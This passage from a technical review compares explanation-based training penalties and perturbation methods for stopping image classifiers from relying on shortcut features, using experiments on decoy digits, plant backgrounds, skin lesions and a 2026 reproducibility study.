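The input-gradient penalty reduced the gradient score to zero, and the GradCAM penalty again had the lowest GradCAM scores, as expected when training directly changes the explanation. The other scores usually fell too, but with CDEP, for example, the GradCAM score on clothing rose from 34.8 to 39.1.

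None of the three explanation methods used for scoring is contextual decomposition, so CDEP never had the advantage of being scored with the method its penalty uses. RBR's penalty contains the input gradient as a factor, which gives it an indirect advantage in the gradient columns. CDEP's high scores are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

A score above zero also does not prove that the network uses the square. The network trained with counterexamples classified digits as accurately as one that had never seen a square, but LIME still marked 37% of the square's area as important. Conversely, GradCAM did not highlight the square in Friedrich and colleagues' example heatmap for the unpenalized digit network, although that network's test accuracy showed that it relied on the square.

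Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a reason for caution about heatmaps in general. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the training images. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it didn't appear at all.

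Only the networks trained on the first version depended on the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the class, while networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 whether it matched or not. Yet five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in its measured importance, while whether it had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%.

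Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mainly to conspicuous structure in the image. They did not test GradCAM, LIME or plain input gradients, so their result does not directly invalidate the wrong-reason scores. But a gray square is also conspicuous, and some of its measured importance may be due to that.

### Wrong, partial and empty masks

If a penalty works by training the network to ignore the masked pixels, a misplaced mask should not help. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by masking a 15-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from the squares in the corners. They also tried empty masks and masks that covered only half of the square. The table gives the change in test accuracy compared with no penalty, in percentage points, for digits and then clothing.

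| Method | Correct mask | Half of the square | Wrong place | Empty mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 | +1.0 / +1.3 |
| GradCAM penalty | +18.5 / +20.3 | +9.5 / +12.4 | −4.2 / +7.9 | +1.8 / +0.5 |
| CDEP | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 | +3.5 / +6.0 |
| RBR | +20.2 / +29.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 | +1.5 / +1.4 |
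| HINT | +17.7 / −0.1 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +4.1 / −3.2 | −0.4 / −2.3 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 | +0.2 / −0.4 |

The input-gradient penalty helped with correct masks, helped nearly as much on digits with half masks, and made little difference with wrong ones, as it should. Counterexamples need complete masks because a half-covered square still reveals the class.

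On digits, CDEP gained 17.8 points from wrong masks and 18.2 from correct ones. The standard deviation between runs was below two points for both, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains. On clothing, wrong masks gave two thirds of the gain from correct ones. Friedrich and colleagues say that CDEP appears to fail this sanity check and question the rationale of a method that helps regardless of what the user marks.

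They do not explain how the wrong masks helped, and what follows is inference. The rectangle in the digit images covers pixels that are nearly always black. If black pixels have an input value of zero, the group's CD score is zero at every layer, as it is for an empty mask. The two masks should then give the same result, but the gain from empty masks was small and within the variation between runs. So either the code skips images with empty masks, or the preprocessing gives black a value other than zero.

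If black pixels have a nonzero value, CDEP penalizes the network's response to a flat patch near the edge of the image. A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so weakening that response could also weaken the response to a flat gray square in a corner. If black pixels are zero and the code applies the softmax that Rieger and colleagues use, the penalty depends only on the overall level of the class scores. It would then restrain training in general, which would fit CDEP's low training accuracy on clothing. In both cases, the benefit would be a side effect of a very strong penalty, with $\lambda$ set to a million.

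Given this result, higher test accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned not to use the marked feature, unless a control trained with wrong masks shows no similar gain. The result does not show that the masks have no effect on CDEP in other settings, such as text, where the marked words have nonzero inputs.

By contrast, RBR's accuracy on digits fell by 22.1 points with wrong masks, with a standard deviation of 39.6. These figures roughly match two of the five runs falling to guessing, at about 10% accuracy, while the other three stayed near 88%. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse to guessing. The drop on clothing was larger, possibly because trousers and dresses often reach the top and bottom edges, where the rectangle would cover part of them.

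Annotators may not need to mark many images. When Friedrich and colleagues gave the methods masks for a random subset of the training set, the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen to correct for the squares, while the counterexample method needed considerably more. Squares are unusually easy to correct for with few masks because they look alike and always appear in a corner.

### Adding a penalty after the network has learned the shortcut

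People often discover a shortcut only after training. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained the network normally for 50 epochs, until it relied on the squares, and then applied each method. Every method except CDEP and RBR restored the test accuracy. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering.

Friedrich and colleagues suspect that RBR needed better tuning. Both penalties' formulas suggest another reason, which the experiment did not test. After 50 epochs of exploiting the squares, the network is very confident on its training images, which makes RBR's penalty small. The square probably also dominates the class scores by then, which makes the gradient of CDEP's penalty small. If these explanations are correct, a larger $\lambda$ would help only until the network starts to change, and would then be too large.

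### A harder decoy task and plant images

The penalties that Rieger and colleagues compared had all done well on the original DecoyMNIST, so Heo and colleagues built a harder version with a decoy that fills half the image. In the test images, the decoy corresponds to a randomly chosen wrong digit. They also used the plant task from the original RBR experiments, in which the background helps predict the label. For the test, they replaced the background with the average color of the training images.

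The perturbation methods that they tested on the skin lesions are different ways of approximating one loss. With mask $m$, it is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error, $\alpha$ is a weight and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any masked pixel. Finding the true maximum is usually impossible. PGD-Ex approximates it in seven gradient steps, IBP-Ex uses an upper limit, and Avg-Ex uses an average over random noise.

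This can detect more than a gradient penalty can. For example, the gradient of the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is zero at $(1, 2)$, but if $x_2$ may change by up to 2, the unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, and the loss includes the effect of the larger value.

The table gives the average accuracy over classes and the accuracy on the worst class, both averaged over three runs.

| Method | Decoys, average | Decoys, worst class | Plants, average | Plants, worst class |
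|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1% | 10.5% | 71.3% | 54.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 54.2% |
| Group DRO | 64.1% | 28.1% | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Avg-Ex | 29.5% | 19.5% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6% | 51.4% | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1% | 47.6% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| PGD-Ex and input-gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
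| IBP-Ex and input-gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.0% | 81.7% | 80.1% |

CDEP did no better than ordinary training on either task. Its worst-class accuracy on plants had a standard deviation of 24.7 points, so some runs must have gone far better than others. Combining a perturbation method with the input-gradient penalty worked best on the decoys by a wide margin. On plants, PGD-Ex alone did about as well as the combination.

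The plant test somewhat favors the perturbation methods, because both their training images and the test images have altered backgrounds. The decoy test has this problem to a lesser degree, since its test images contain ordinary decoys paired with the wrong digits.

Heo and colleagues explain the success of the combination with two measurements on the decoy images. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the input-gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. Relative to the gradient on the digit, it was 0.26 with the input-gradient penalty and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. The input-gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to the whole image, including the digit, while IBP-Ex preserved the response to the digit but left some response to the decoy. Combining the two methods made both measurements small.

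Perturbation works less well when the masked region is large. As an example, Heo and colleagues take a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, but the model can average that noise away. The relevant feature ends up with a weight of

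$$\frac{K}{K + D}$$

With $K = 10$, this is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features but only 0.025 for 390, about half the pixels of an MNIST image. This may be why Avg-Ex did so poorly on the decoys. PGD-Ex searches for the worst change instead of using a random one, but the search becomes harder as the number of masked pixels grows. On the skin lesions, it also took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training.

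A smaller test used a pretrained ResNet-18 and photographs from six ImageNet classes, with masks marking the irrelevant regions. Adding noise to those regions reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 87.5% without a penalty, and from 94.6% to 93.8% with PGD-Ex and the input-gradient penalty together. The input-gradient penalty alone reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 88.3%. The test did not include CDEP.

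### How fair the comparison was to CDEP

Heo and colleagues caution that their decoy dataset contains far more misleading pixels than the original. They also left out pretraining to treat all the methods equally, and they think this may explain CDEP's poor results here and on the skin lesions.

The choice of $\lambda$ could be another reason. Heo and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 for CDEP, whereas Friedrich and colleagues needed a million on the original DecoyMNIST. Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay, which keeps the weights small, for the input-gradient penalty but not for CDEP. They argue that all such penalties depend on this kind of regularization, so CDEP may have had too little of it.

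On the harder decoys, adding CDEP to PGD-Ex raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%. Adding a penalty on integrated gradients raised it slightly less, to 80.5%, and adding the input-gradient penalty still raised it the most, to 96.9%.

### Why a penalty at the training points may not be enough

An input-gradient penalty controls the output's slope only at the training examples. Suppose an irrelevant feature $x$ is always 0 or 1 in training, and the output depends on it as $\sin^2(\pi x)$. The slope is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, yet the output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 0.5$.

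Making the network smoother extends the penalty's effect from the training points to the whole input space. If the slope can change by at most $M$ for each unit of $x$, then at a distance $d$ from a training point with zero slope, the output can differ from its value at that point by at most $Md^2/2$. But general ways of making $M$ small, such as weight decay, also limit how sharply the network can respond to relevant features.

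In the Gaussian-process result of Heo and colleagues, a length scale determines how quickly the fitted function can vary. With a gradient penalty, they derive a lower limit on how much the output changes when the irrelevant feature changes. This limit is proportional to $\alpha/\beta$, the expected value of one over the squared length scale, so only very smooth functions make it small. (These are parameters of the Gaussian process, and not the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ used earlier.) For training on perturbed inputs, they derive an upper limit instead:

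$$|f(x + \delta) - f(x)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}\, f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta$ is a change in the irrelevant feature, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along that feature from any input to its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the largest distance along the irrelevant feature from any input to the nearest input on which the network has low loss. Searching more thoroughly for damaging perturbations reduces $C$, so the limit can shrink even if the function becomes no smoother.

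They also analyze a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose gradients for the irrelevant features are zero at every training point. Their bound on the change in output grows with the squared size of the weights. Because this is only an upper bound, it shows that small weights limit the change, but not that large weights must cause one.

A further test on the plants supports the argument. Heo and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the background and measured accuracy on the worst class:

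| Training | Noise 1 | Noise 10 | Noise 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.5% | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 66.1% | 53.4% | 34.8% |
| PGD-Ex and input-gradient penalty | 67.2% | 60.6% | 50.8% |

With weak noise, the input-gradient penalty alone performed as well as the combination. As the backgrounds moved further from those in training, it did worse than the combination, which one would expect of a penalty that works only near the training points.

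Heo and colleagues say only that their result "may also hold" for other linear explanation methods, in which the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. Their argument applies to LRP-0 in a ReLU network, where relevance equals the input times the gradient and is therefore linear in this sense. The argument does not strictly cover the epsilon rule or contextual decomposition, because both divide by quantities that depend on the network's activations.

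The concern still applies to both, since training calculates their scores only on the training images. However, there is evidence that the ISNet penalty can work beyond those images. When Bassi and colleagues removed the planted shapes or made them misleading, the ISNets' F1 scores stayed the same. The networks had already seen each misleading shape beside another class, so the shapes were not entirely new.

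Contextual decomposition (CD) has a different weakness that smoothing would not fix. In the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the CD score misses the effect of $x_2$ at every positive value of $x_2$, so even training examples covering the whole input space would not help. The perturbation methods would reveal this effect because they alter $x_2$ and observe the output.

Some perturbation methods need no human masks. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for regions whose removal moves the prediction toward another class, fills them with blurred or averaged pixels, and trains on the altered image with its original label, so the network must find other evidence. With CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, this raised accuracy on the art and cartoons in ImageNet-R by 18 points. The method can hide a useful part of the object as easily as a shortcut,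 so it broadens what the network relies on without excluding a particular feature.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender cite CDEP, RBR and the input-gradient penalty as earlier work in their 2026 reproducibility study but test none of them. They test five methods for correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut: Group DRO, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), deep feature reweighting (DFR) and projective ClArC (P-ClArC). DFR retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group, and P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from a hidden layer.

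RR-ClArC is the closest relative of the penalties in the other comparisons. Its loss term is

$$\Big(\nabla_a\big[m \cdot f(a)\big]\cdot v\Big)^2$$

where $a$ is the hidden layer's activations, $f(a)$ the resulting class scores and $v$ the direction that represents the shortcut. The method can estimate $v$ from the covariance between the activations and a label for the shortcut. The vector $m$ gives each class a weight, for example a random $1$ or $-1$. Random signs make it harder for effects on different classes to cancel, as they can in a joint LRP heatmap. In effect, this is an input-gradient penalty with a direction in place of the mask.

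Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images of at least one class. The table gives accuracy for five of the nine datasets, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The last row gives the average over all nine datasets.

| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
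|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer tissue, hospital's color cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
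| Average over nine datasets | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD had the highest average, followed by RR-ClArC. But on a second version of the tissue images, neither improved on the 75.4% obtained without correction, while DFR reached 81.8%.

CFKD also had a teacher that the other methods lacked, a network trained on data without the shortcut, which labeled CFKD's altered images in place of a human expert. The other methods received labels for the shortcut instead. DFR and Group DRO started from networks that often already classified their training images perfectly, which left little error to correct. Bender had also helped develop CFKD, so the study is not fully independent either.

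RR-ClArC was unstable. Small changes in its settings could greatly change the result, and settings that worked on one version of a dataset could fail on another. When labels from an automatic tool replaced the true ones, its accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. On the artificial squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the automatic labels were almost identical to the true ones.

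Delzer and Bender attribute much of this to the small number of validation images. In most of their datasets, the smallest groups had only two validation images each. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. The settings with the best validation results were often not the best on the test set.

Someone choosing $\lambda$ for an explanation penalty faces the same difficulty. Heo and colleagues avoided it on their harder decoys by validating on images with mismatched decoys. Users whose images nearly all contain the shortcut cannot do this, and the same penalty may help them less than these comparisons suggest.
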